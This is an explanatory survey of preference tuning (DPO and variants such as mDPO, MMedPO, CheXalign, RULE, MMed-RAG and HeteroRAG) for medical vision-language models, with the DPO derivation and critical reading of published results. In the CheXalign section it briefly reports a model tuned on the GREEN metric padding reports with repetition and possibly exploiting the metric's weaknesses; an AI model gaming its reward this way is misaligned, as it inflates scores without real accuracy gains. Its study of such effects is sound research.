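Looking facts up in a graph leaves the model unchanged. If a model tends to write "left lower lobe" when the opacity is on the right, it will do so again for the next patient, whatever triples the search returns. Supporters of preference tuning argue that many hallucinations arise this way, when the model writes a common phrase that the image contradicts. One-time training can weaken this tendency, and the model then answers at its usual speed with no graph to search or maintain.

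### Habits of the language model

The clearest example is the report that compares an X-ray with an earlier one the model never received. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to remove such comparisons from about 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". They then tuned a model to prefer each edited report to the original. Lines mentioning earlier examinations became 3.2 to 4.8 times rarer, with little change in automatic measures of clinical accuracy. The tuning worked even though GPT-4 had caught only about 60 per cent of the comparisons.

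Other habits are harder to spot because the model seems to have read the image. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, asked 17 models whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes on 129 microscope slides. Each model answered from the whole slide, from the region a human expert had marked, and from a blank image. Most models gave the same answers in all three conditions.

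A model's tendency to give the usual answer despite the image seems to be a matter of degree. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict the expected answer. Blurring an image made the models rely on it less, and restoring only the unexpected object made them rely on it more. This is discouraging for medicine, where the decisive finding may be a faint patch and the usual answer is "normal".

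Prompts can also influence models' answers. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), experimenters told GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick that an image probably showed a particular unusual anatomy, and that they should answer otherwise only on direct visual evidence. The models were sensitive to this suggestion, but it isn't a practical remedy because the person writing the prompt must already know the right answer.

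Supervised fine-tuning, the obvious way to change a model's behavior, can also make wrong answers more likely. On school mathematics problems, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found that training only on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones to almost the same level. The same could easily happen with "right lower lobe" and "left lower lobe", which share most of their words. Preference tuning trains the model on both the right and wrong answers, and makes the wrong one less likely relative to the right one.

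### Deriving the DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference tuning, developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that developers can pursue the same goal with a single loss and no separate reward model.

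Let x stand for the image and question together, y for an answer and r(x, y) for its reward. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β controls how strongly divergence is penalized. Without that penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to earn a high reward.

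For each x, the best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, substitute it into the goal, which becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. In other words, the best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

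Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to compute. However, rearranging the formula gives the reward as

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

and preferences depend only on differences between rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same term β log Z(x), so it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of this probability, gives the DPO loss:

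L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The preferred answer is y_w (w for "win") and the rejected answer is y_l (l for "lose"). Each log-ratio measures how much training has changed an answer's probability. Zero means no change, and a positive value means the answer has become more likely. The whole expression inside σ is the margin. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. Each training step then pushes up the probability of y_w relative to that of y_l, and gives the most weight to pairs with low or negative margins.

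### A worked example

Suppose the preferred answer for the woman's X-ray is "right lower lobe", the rejected answer is "left lower lobe", and β is 0.1. After some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474.

Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, but the correct answer is now less likely than it was before training. The table shows a possible outcome if the reference model gave the correct answer 10 per cent of the time.

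| | Reference model | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −1 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right lower lobe" (correct) | 10% | 74% | 4% |
| "Left lower lobe" | 60% | 3% | 0.1% |
| All other answers | 30% | 23% | 96% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |

In the last column, the model has learned to avoid the rejected answer, but it now nearly always outputs something else, such as "no opacity". The loss is the same for this outcome as for the good one because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

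Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer in practice. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in the worst case, while that of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to others, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers also lose probability on test data.

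The effect was strongest when the model's internal vectors for the two answers were similar. Razin and colleagues did not test medical pairs, but this could be a problem in medicine, where the most useful pairs may differ only in the word "left" or "right".

A common remedy is to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which penalises a low probability for the preferred answer itself. In the form used by *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, and written out in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), the loss becomes

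L = L_DPO − (α / |y_w|) × log π(y_w | x)

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the preferred answer and α sets the weight of the new term. With α = 1, and counting the answer as one token for simplicity, the loss is 0.78 for the good outcome in the table and 3.78 for the bad one. On the mathematics problems, preferred solutions lost probability under plain DPO and gained it with the NLL term, and test accuracy was higher. The term does not solve everything, though. In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues did better by removing the most similar pairs from the training data.

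### Where medical preference pairs come from

Asking radiologists to compare thousands of answers would be very expensive, so most developers produce the pairs automatically. Kim and colleagues adapted three common recipes to medical images.

One way to build preference pairs is to take the reference answer as the preferred one and have GPT-4o insert errors into a copy. The developer can choose the kind of error, such as swapping left and right if the concern is left-right errors. The drawback, according to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), is that the inserted errors are not the model's own. Training against them may do little to reduce the mistakes that LLaVA-Med makes.

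Another method adds random noise to the image and has the model answer from the noisy version. The noise hides much of what the model needs to see, so its answer is likely to reflect patterns learned in training rather than the image. This answer becomes the rejected one, so the errors now come from the model itself. But the model can guess correctly, especially when most scans are normal, and the pair then trains it against a true statement.

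The last method has the model answer the same question many times and ranks the results. Kim and colleagues drew 20 answers, ranked them with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference, and kept the best and the worst. Both are answers the model might really give, but Yang and colleagues point out that they may share a hallucination, which the comparison then does nothing to remove. Word overlap also barely changes when an answer names the wrong side of the body.

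Yang and colleagues tried to combine expert correction with the model's own errors. They had GPT-4V correct the model's answers with as few changes as possible, then used supervised fine-tuning on the corrections so that the model could plausibly produce them before DPO began. With 4,800 training items, their method led to lower hallucination rates on everyday photographs than an earlier method trained on 16,000. In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also argue for preference pairs that the model generates itself, and add that many existing pairs have little to do with the image.

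Long reports are also harder to compare, because two versions may differ in a hundred words of which only one matters. Banerjee and colleagues addressed this by giving less or no weight to lines unrelated to earlier examinations. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) criticises other methods for applying DPO to whole reports, in which clinical findings are mixed with irrelevant differences in wording.

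### Pairs of images

A model trained on preference pairs about images may not learn to use the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination on everyday pictures.

Both answers in an ordinary preference pair come with the same image, so the model can lower the loss by using differences in the text alone. For instance, if the errors GPT-4o inserts have a recognisable style, the model can learn to avoid that style without learning anything about lungs.

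mDPO therefore adds pairs in which the answer stays fixed and the image changes. If m_w is the original image, m_l a corrupted copy and q the question, the conditional preference optimisation (CoPO) loss is

L_CoPO = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_w, q)] − β log[π(y_w | m_l, q) / π_ref(y_w | m_l, q)] )

If training made "right lower lobe" more likely by the same factor for every image, both log-ratios would rise equally and the loss would stay the same. The loss falls only if the answer's probability grows by a larger factor with the original image than with the corrupted one. mDPO adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss, along with an "anchor" term that penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. The anchor has much the same effect as the NLL term.

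Bunny hallucinated in 58 per cent of its MMHalBench answers before tuning, 56 per cent after DPO and 42 per cent after mDPO. Removing the CoPO term from mDPO raised the rate to 53 per cent, and removing the anchor raised it to 48 per cent, so CoPO's image pairs mattered more than the anchor. On AMBER, another test with everyday pictures, the share of objects present that Bunny's descriptions covered also fell from 76 to 67 per cent, so some of its improvement may have come from saying less. But the larger LLaVA-1.5 lost no coverage on AMBER, while its share of hallucinated responses fell from 35 to 25 per cent.

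Small random crops worked better as corrupted images than unrelated pictures, which were too easy to tell apart from the originals. But cropping is risky with medical images. If the crop of the woman's X-ray still shows the opacity in its original location, "right lower lobe" is as correct for the corrupted image as for the original, and the loss penalises the model for recognising this.

Real images with different findings avoid this problem. In Pair-DPO, Zhang and colleagues matched slides from two patients with the same cancer type and source hospital, where only one patient's pathology report recorded a finding such as necrosis (dead tissue). Training makes "present" more likely on the slide with necrosis than on the slide without it, and the reverse for "absent". The question, cancer type and hospital are the same for both slides, so the model can't lower the loss by relying on them.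 On their own benchmark, the tuned model gained 15.3 per cent from image evidence, compared with 2.8 per cent for the best published model. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) also trains with real, similar-looking images that have different labels. Pair-DPO's labels are sometimes wrong for the image, because a report describes a patient's whole specimen and a slide shows only one section of it.

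### MMedPO

*MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) combined text pairs and image pairs and weighted each by its clinical relevance. The researchers argued that the rejected answers in earlier methods were too implausible. A model learns little from rejecting "a gallstone in the right lobe of the lung" because it would hardly ever write that.

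To make a text pair, MMedPO samples several answers from LLaVA-Med 1.5, and GPT-4o picks the one that conflicts most with the reference answer. If none is badly wrong, GPT-4o writes a false version of the reference. Three medical language models then rate the rejected answer's clinical relevance from 0 to 1 without seeing the image. Each can accept the previous score or replace it, and if they do not agree after five rounds, the system uses the average score.

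To make an image pair, MMedPO uses a tool called MedKLIP to mark the region most likely to show disease, then adds noise to that region only. MMedPO labels the correct answer "preferred" when it is paired with the clean image and "rejected" when it is paired with the noisy one. MedKLIP's confidence in the region serves as the relevance score.

One loss covers both kinds of pair:

L = −s × log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x*) / π_ref(y_l | x*)] )

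Here s is the rescaled relevance score, and x* is the input on the rejected side. Both sides of a text pair have the same image, so x* = x, while both sides of an image pair have the same answer, so y_l = y_w. Since s lies between 0.75 and 1.25, the most relevant pair counts at most 1.67 times as much as the least relevant.

Adding noise to the lesion makes sense for a question like "Where is the opacity?" but less sense for "Is this an X-ray or a CT scan?". The correct answer to the second question is just as clear from the noisy image, yet the training penalises the model for giving it.

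Zhu and colleagues built about 19,000 pairs from SLAKE, VQA-RAD, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR, half of them text pairs and half image pairs. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs. The table gives recall for open questions and accuracy for closed ones, in per cent. "Best rival" is the highest score in each column among the six other tuning methods they tried.

| Model | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed |
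|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med 1.5 | 44.3 | 61.3 | 29.2 | 64.0 |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 50.5 | 65.6 | 31.4 | 64.3 |
| with plain DPO | 49.3 | 62.0 | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| with best rival | 52.7 | 70.5 | 33.3 | 65.1 |
| with MMedPO | 54.0 | 73.1 | 36.4 | 66.5 |
| with fine-tuning, then MMedPO | 55.2 | 75.2 | 34.0 | 67.6 |

MMedPO had the highest score in all four columns, beating the next-best method by 1.3 to 3.1 percentage points. The paper reports gains over the "best baseline" of 15.8 per cent on open questions and 10.3 per cent on closed ones, but these are relative improvements over plain DPO, which was not the best baseline. The VQA-RAD test has only 451 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller gains could be noise. In Kim and colleagues' independent comparison, MMedPO did slightly worse on question answering than supervised fine-tuning.

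In report generation, the MMedPO paper claims improvements over the best baseline of 61.9 per cent on IU-Xray and 26.0 per cent on MIMIC-CXR. The published scores do not support the 61.9 per cent figure for IU-Xray, where MMedPO beat the best baseline by 11 to 15 per cent on the three measures used. Supervised fine-tuning alone came close to MMedPO, with a ROUGE-L of 28.9 against 29.5, so most of the gain over the original model may come from learning how IU-Xray reports are worded. All three measures compare wording and do not count hallucinations.

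The ablations give only modest support to the clinical ideas. Weighting pairs by relevance added between 0.3 and 2.0 points on the two question-answering datasets and much more on IU-Xray, where the average score for image pairs rose from 19.3 to 25.0. But adding noise to the lesion was barely better than adding it to the whole image. The two methods scored 59.9 and 58.9 on SLAKE, and almost the same as each other on VQA-RAD and IU-Xray. Image pairs seem useful for reports, but apparently little of the benefit comes from finding the lesion.

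### CheXalign

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) produced far more pairs by using reports radiologists had already written. For each X-ray, a model writes four reports, and a program scores each against the radiologist's. The highest-scoring report becomes the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The program does not need to interpret the image because the radiologist has already done so.

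They tried GREEN, a measure specific to radiology, and BERTScore, which compares the meaning of any two texts. The models were CheXagent, with eight billion parameters and 80,000 training examples, and the newer CheXagent-2, with three billion parameters and 148,000 examples. Besides DPO, they tested four related losses on CheXagent, including KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

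With the settings that gave the best GREEN score, tuning CheXagent on GREEN with DPO lengthened its average report from 56 words to 140, mostly by repetition. Hein and colleagues therefore chose their settings with a version of GREEN that penalizes reports longer than the radiologist's, dividing the score by the ratio of the generated report's length to the radiologist's. This brought the average down to 69 words.

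A model tuned on GREEN will probably score well on GREEN, so CheXbert is the fairer test. CheXagent's average CheXbert score rose from 47.9 to 51.4 with DPO and GREEN, to 53.7 with DPO and BERTScore, and to 54.6 with KTO and BERTScore. BERTScore, a general measure that takes less compute, thus produced better results than the specialised GREEN, possibly because the models had learned to exploit GREEN's weaknesses. The stronger CheXagent-2 gained much less, rising from 55.1 to 56.4 with GREEN and not improving with BERTScore. Average accuracy on six other chest X-ray tasks hardly changed for either model, although CheXagent-2 lost 2.7 points on question answering when tuned with GREEN.

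These are real gains in recognising findings, and they required no new human labels. But CheXbert does not record which side a finding is on, so the scores don't measure whether left–right errors became rarer. A radiologist also examined three cases in detail. In one, CheXagent-2 had wrongly called the lungs clear apart from one opacity and missed small collections of fluid on both sides. The tuned model corrected both errors but still described the heart as "enlarged but stable", which implies a comparison with an earlier X-ray. Radiologists' reports are full of such comparisons, so scoring a model's output against those reports does little to penalise them.

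### What the pairs cannot supply

DPO trains the model to prefer one answer over another, but it adds no facts that those answers lack. If no training pair mentions levofloxacin and myasthenia gravis, DPO won't teach the model that the combination is dangerous. A developer could write a pair in which "avoid levofloxacin" is preferred to "levofloxacin is suitable", but the developer would have to supply that fact. For this reason, some methods use a knowledge graph to build or score the pairs.

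Pairs drawn from the model's own answers are limited by what the model already gets right. If all four of CheXagent's reports miss the opacity, the preferred report misses it too, and training rewards whatever else made that report score higher.

A correct answer written by someone else raises a different problem, because the reference model may be very unlikely to give it. The formula for π* multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero whatever the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO therefore cannot properly learn answers that the reference model would almost never give. Suppose the correct answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, and training raises its log-ratio to +10 while the rejected answer's stays the same. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.313, lower than for the good outcome in the worked example, but the model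 would give the correct answer only about twice in 100,000 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer first, as Yang and colleagues do, makes it likely enough for DPO to learn.

Even a fact that the model learns successfully is harder to update than a knowledge-graph triple, because changing the learned fact takes new preference pairs and another round of training.

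## The case for doing both: training a model to judge what it retrieves

A knowledge graph stores facts where people can check and edit them, and preference tuning can change how a model uses the text in its prompt. Supporters of combining the two want to keep the facts in the graph and train the model to use retrieved text well.

Models need this training because retrieved text sometimes makes their answers worse. Suppose a model correctly places the woman's opacity in the right lower lobe, but the search returns the report of a similar patient whose pneumonia was on the left. The model may change its answer to "left lower lobe". It may also copy a correct statement from a report without using the image, and a model that does this is likely to copy wrong statements too.

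### How often retrieved text misleads

In *RULE*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-Med 1.5 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and images of the retina, with and without retrieved reports of similar cases. Depending on the dataset, the model answered 22 to 36 per cent of the questions used to build their training data correctly without the reports but incorrectly with them. These errors made up 47 to 59 per cent of all its mistakes with the reports.

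*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), by the same lead authors, tested whether models copy from retrieved reports. It replaced each retinal image with a noisy one from a case with a different correct answer, but kept the reports retrieved for the original. In the cases where LLaVA-Med no longer gave the original answer without the reports, it gave that answer 55 per cent of the time with them, so it must have been following the text. GPT-4o did this in 13 per cent. Retrieval also turned 43 per cent of LLaVA-Med's correct answers on this dataset into wrong ones. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was harder to mislead, but retrieval still turned 25 per cent of its correct answers into wrong ones.

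### RULE

RULE tries to limit the damage by controlling how many reports the model receives and by training it on cases where reports misled it. The search uses an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to place each image's vector close to its report's vector. For a new image, it returns the k reports from the dataset's training set whose vectors are closest to the image's. If k is too small, the reports may miss a finding, and if it is too large, they include irrelevant cases.

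To choose k, the developer sets a maximum acceptable error rate α and a tolerance δ, the allowed chance of approving a value of k whose true error rate is above α. The developer then measures the model's error rate FR(k) on n validation questions and calculates

p(k) = min{ exp(−n × h(FR(k), α)), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈n × FR(k)⌉) }

h(a, α) = a log(a / α) + (1 − a) log((1 − a) / (1 − α))

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors a model with error rate α would make on n questions, and any FR(k) above α counts as α in the first term. A small p(k) means that so few errors would be surprising if the true rate were α. In the simplest version, the developer accepts k if p(k) is at most δ divided by the number of values tested.

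For example, suppose α is 15 per cent, δ is 10 per cent, and the developer tests five values of k on 1,000 questions. The cut-off for p is then 0.02. A measured error rate of 13 per cent gives a p of about 0.11 and fails, while 11 per cent gives a p below 0.001 and passes.

The guarantee holds only if the validation questions and later questions are drawn independently from the same source. Using the model at a new hospital would break that assumption. The assumption is doubtful even within one dataset, because Xia and colleagues generated several questions from each report, and a model that misreads an image may get all of them wrong. The bound also covers only the average error rate, so it gives no assurance about any particular patient.

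The preference pairs come from questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but wrongly with it. In each pair, the reference answer is preferred and the model's wrong answer is rejected. The three datasets yielded 4,944 pairs. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions, which GPT-4 wrote from the reports. Beam search, which follows several possible wordings of an answer before choosing one, uses no retrieval or extra training.

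| Version of LLaVA-Med 1.5 | IU-Xray (%) | Harvard-FairVLMed, retina (%) | MIMIC-CXR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.5 | 63.0 | 75.8 |
| Beam search | 76.9 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| Retrieval | 77.2 | 66.2 | 67.4 |
| Retrieval with calibrated k | 78.6 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| Retrieval and preference tuning | 84.1 | 84.8 | 80.1 |
| RULE, complete | 87.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |

On MIMIC-CXR, plain retrieval lowered the model's score by more than eight points, and preference tuning then raised it above the original model's. This is good evidence for tuning a model that will use retrieval. But the gains over the original model make RULE look better than it is, since beam search alone came within about two points of RULE on the same dataset.

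It is also unclear how much the model learned about judging reports. The table doesn't include a version with preference tuning but no retrieval, and the training questions had the same yes-or-no format as the test. When Xia and colleagues tuned the model on image descriptions instead, accuracy on the retinal images was 67.5 per cent, against 84.8 with yes-or-no questions. They conclude that descriptions fail to teach the model to balance reports against its own knowledge, but practice with the question format could also explain some of the difference.

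RULE's preference pairs all come from cases where retrieval made the model's answer worse. A model could therefore lower the loss by relying less on retrieved text in general, even when it is correct.

### MMed-RAG

MMed-RAG keeps RULE's pairs, in which the reports misled the model, and adds two other kinds. The first uses questions the model got wrong alone but right with the reports, and training teaches it to prefer the right answer. The second discourages copying from the reports. If the model gives the correct answer with both the real image and a noisy, unrelated one, training teaches it to prefer that answer with the real image and reject it with the other. The loss for these pairs is the DPO loss with a different input on the rejected side, as in MMedPO.

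A classifier also identifies each image as radiology, ophthalmology or pathology before the search, and a separate retriever handles each type. On IU-Xray, the specialised retriever raised accuracy from 75.5 to 84.8 per cent, while three retrievers trained on all image types together gave between 72.1 and 79.1 per cent.

The number of reports now varies from one image to the next. If S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on are the similarity scores of the reports in descending order, the system calculates

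u_i = log(S_i / S_{i+1})

and discards everything after report i once u_i exceeds a threshold. With scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.50, the values of u are about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.42, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep three reports. The rule responds only to a sudden drop. If all the reports are about equally irrelevant, it keeps them all.

Xia and colleagues tested MMed-RAG on RULE's three datasets and two pathology sets. It beat RULE by 1.7 points on IU-Xray and 0.8 on the retinal images, but trailed it by 0.4 on MIMIC-CXR. The gains on the pathology sets were larger (4.0 and 3.1 points). On the retinal images, the copying rate fell from 55 to 28 per cent, and the share of correct answers that retrieval made wrong fell from 43 to 8 per cent. These are large improvements in the behaviour that the preference pairs target, although copying remained common.

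The three kinds of preference pairs seem to complement each other. On IU-Xray, the average of accuracy, F1 and area under the curve was 79.6 with retrieval and the adaptive cut-off but no tuning. It rose to between 80.2 and 81.3 after tuning on one kind of pair, and to 85.6 with all three. But the full set has about three times as many pairs as any single kind, so some of the gain may come from more training data.

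Xia and colleagues also prove that the image pairs make the model's answers more sensitive to the image, provided the original model used the image very little. Greater sensitivity doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that changes its answer whenever the image changes may still confuse left and right.

RULE and MMed-RAG retrieve reports about other patients rather than triples from a knowledge graph, and the model has to judge the two differently. The triple (levofloxacin, avoid in, myasthenia gravis) applies to every patient with the disease, so the model must decide whether it is relevant and correct. A report of a left-sided opacity may be correct about the patient it describes but wrong about the patient whose image the model is interpreting. Success in handling such reports is therefore only indirect evidence that the same training would work with a graph.

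Both systems also search with the image alone, so they fetch the same reports whether the doctor asks about the lungs or the heart. *Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (2026) criticises retrieval based on a single input and combines the image and the question into one query.

### HeteroRAG

*HeteroRAG* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) added a knowledge graph to this kind of system. It retrieves reports and searches five text sources: research papers, Wikipedia, medical books, clinical guidelines and the UMLS graph. Its version of the graph has 1.7 million terms and 2.9 million relations. The main experiments use Lingshu-7B, a newer medical vision-language model with seven billion parameters.

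A query to the graph has two parts, a term and a relation. For the doctor's question about antibiotics, it might be "levofloxacin, contraindications". The software fetches the definition of levofloxacin and every relation one step away from it, then a reranking model keeps the ten relations that best match "contraindications". If the graph contains the warning about myasthenia gravis, one step is enough to reach it. The system looks up only one graph term per question, so it can't follow a chain from pneumonia to a bacterium to an antibiotic, which would need two steps.

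A second seven-billion-parameter model, the query generator, reads the image and question and writes a separate query for each source. To train it, Chen and colleagues had the larger Lingshu-32B write six queries per source for each training question and judge whether the retrieved text supported the reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the query generator to reproduce the useful queries, and DPO then trained it to prefer them to the useless ones. Medical researchers checked 500 of Lingshu-32B's judgements and agreed with 84 per cent of them.

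HeteroRAG draws its reports from a much larger collection than MMed-RAG's, with 1.1 million radiology image-report pairs alone. In a test on radiology images, its retriever placed the matching report among its top five results 79 per cent of the time. A retriever that Chen and colleagues trained on MMed-RAG's data did so 32 per cent of the time.

### The woman's X-ray as three preference pairs

HeteroRAG then applies DPO to the model that writes the answers. The table shows how the woman's case could produce each kind of pair.

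| Fault | How the model behaved | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the image | With a retrieved report of a right-sided opacity, it answered "right lower lobe" for her X-ray and for an unrelated one | "Right lower lobe", with her X-ray | "Right lower lobe", with the unrelated X-ray |
| Failing to use good evidence | It called levofloxacin suitable without the retrieved documents and unsuitable with the warning | "Unsuitable", with the warning in the prompt | "Suitable", with the warning in the prompt |
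| Being misled by bad evidence | It answered "right lower lobe" alone and "left lower lobe" after receiving another patient's report | "Right lower lobe", with that report in the prompt | "Left lower lobe", with that report in the prompt |

For the unrelated X-ray, the system picks the training image least similar to hers. It also requires that the model not answer "right lower lobe" for that image when it has no retrieved text. These rules make it likely, but not certain, that "right lower lobe" is wrong there.

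The drug pair and the misled pair have the same structure. In both, the prompt contains all the retrieved text, and training rewards the right answer over the wrong one. No label marks the warning as good evidence or the other patient's report as bad. The model has to infer the difference from the text and the image, so the balance of the two kinds of pair in the training data probably affects how much it relies on retrieved text in general.

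HeteroRAG builds these pairs for reports, for documents, and for both together. It groups graph facts with passages from books and the other text sources as documents, so no pair tests the model's response to a graph fact on its own. It also produces no pair when the model is wrong both with and without retrieved text, and these may be the hardest cases.

### What HeteroRAG gained

The table gives accuracy on five datasets. Chen and colleagues tuned the model on training questions from these same datasets. DME-VQA covers retinal images, and PathMMU and PathVQA cover pathology. MIRA also retrieves both reports and documents, but it trains the answering model with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. All the retrieval methods had access to the same material.

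| System | VQA-RAD (%) | SLAKE (%) | DME-VQA (%) | PathMMU (%) | PathVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 72.79 | 83.65 | 81.92 | 57.36 | 77.38 |
| with MMed-RAG | 75.74 | 86.06 | 80.70 | 68.06 | 85.67 |
| with MIRA | 76.84 | 84.38 | 87.95 | 74.25 | 92.10 |
| with HeteroRAG | 81.99 | 87.50 | 88.56 | 75.59 | 90.83 |

HeteroRAG did best on four of the five tests. Some of its leads were very small, such as the one over MMed-RAG on SLAKE, which was six of 416 questions. Its gain over the original model on VQA-RAD is more convincing, at 25 of 272 questions. MIRA's win on PathVQA shows that supervised fine-tuning can match preference tuning when the test resembles the training data.

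Chen and colleagues scored generated reports with RaTEScore, which compares their medical terms with those in the reference reports. HeteroRAG raised Lingshu-7B's score from 53.3 to 60.7 on MIMIC-CXR and from 58.0 to 65.9 on IU-Xray. But beam search without retrieval reached 65.3 on IU-Xray.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has read the image or copied a retrieved report. In one published example, the report HeteroRAG generated repeats word for word a retrieved report's sentence about low lung volumes and probable atelectasis (partly collapsed lung). The radiologist had written the same sentence, so it was right, but the example doesn't show whether the model checked it against the image.

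### What the graph and the tuning each added

The five familiar datasets do not separate the effects of the graph from those of the preference tuning. The ablations use three other test sets with no training questions. These are the average accuracies across the three.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B, no retrieval | 68.3 |
| Lingshu-7B after supervised fine-tuning, no retrieval | 73.7 |
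| HeteroRAG, complete | 79.8 |
| without guidelines | 77.9 |
| without research papers | 77.5 |
| without Wikipedia | 76.5 |
| without the graph | 76.1 |
| without books | 74.4 |
| without reports | 73.1 |
| without any documents | 69.1 |
| without any retrieval | 68.3 |

Removing the graph lowered the average score by 3.7 points, more than removing any other text source except books. The drop was 1.8 points on radiology questions, 2.8 on eye images and 6.4 on pathology. This is some of the best evidence that a graph can help a vision-language model that already has plenty of text to search. However, the graph query returns a definition as well as relations, and the paper does not test them separately, so a good medical dictionary might have provided part of the benefit.

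The ablation may also exaggerate the value of each source, because the model could have learned to depend on having all of them. With reports but no documents, HeteroRAG averaged 69.1 per cent. FactMM-RAG, a simpler method that uses only reports, averaged 75.6 per cent on the same three sets, so reports alone are evidently more useful than HeteroRAG's score suggests.

Without any retrieval, HeteroRAG's tuned model scored 68.3 per cent, no better than the original, so the tuning apparently taught it to use retrieved text and added little internal knowledge. Supporters of combining retrieval with tuning would hope for this result, but it also means that the system depends heavily on its search.

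Chen and colleagues give less detail on how much preference tuning added to retrieval. They report that it gave higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning on the same reports and documents, and that leaving out any one kind of preference pair lowered accuracy. Each kind also reduced the fault it targeted. Their results support using the graph and preference tuning separately, but they did not compare the graph's benefit before and after tuning, so the results do not show that tuning makes the graph more useful.

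DPO also improved the query generator. Average accuracy was 77.1 per cent when the generator was trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, and 79.8 per cent after DPO. The method for tuning the answering model stayed the same, so the 2.7-point gain came from better searches.

Lingshu-32B attributed 63 per cent of HeteroRAG's remaining wrong answers to a failure to combine adequate evidence with the image, 29 per cent to missing evidence, and 6 per cent to visual details beyond the model's ability. In the text-only diabetes system, by contrast, nearly all the omissions came from failed searches. Lingshu-32B can misread images too, so it may have attributed some visual errors to poor use of evidence. Even so, preference tuning does not seem to have solved the problem it was designed for.

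### A graph that ranks reports

Another 2026 system uses a graph without giving its facts to the model. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities*, present MCRAG, which uses a graph of causal links to rank retrieved reports. A vision-language model proposes links such as opacity to pneumonia, and people remove the implausible ones. Each report R then receives the score

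score(R) = (1 − α) × log p(finding, diagnosis | image) + α × similarity(image, R)

where α here sets the balance between the two terms. If the graph runs from image to finding to diagnosis, the probability in the first term is p(finding | image) × p(diagnosis | finding). A report that combines an opacity with pneumonia would score well for the woman's X-ray. If the links do not record a side, a report about the left lung would score as well as one about the right on this term.

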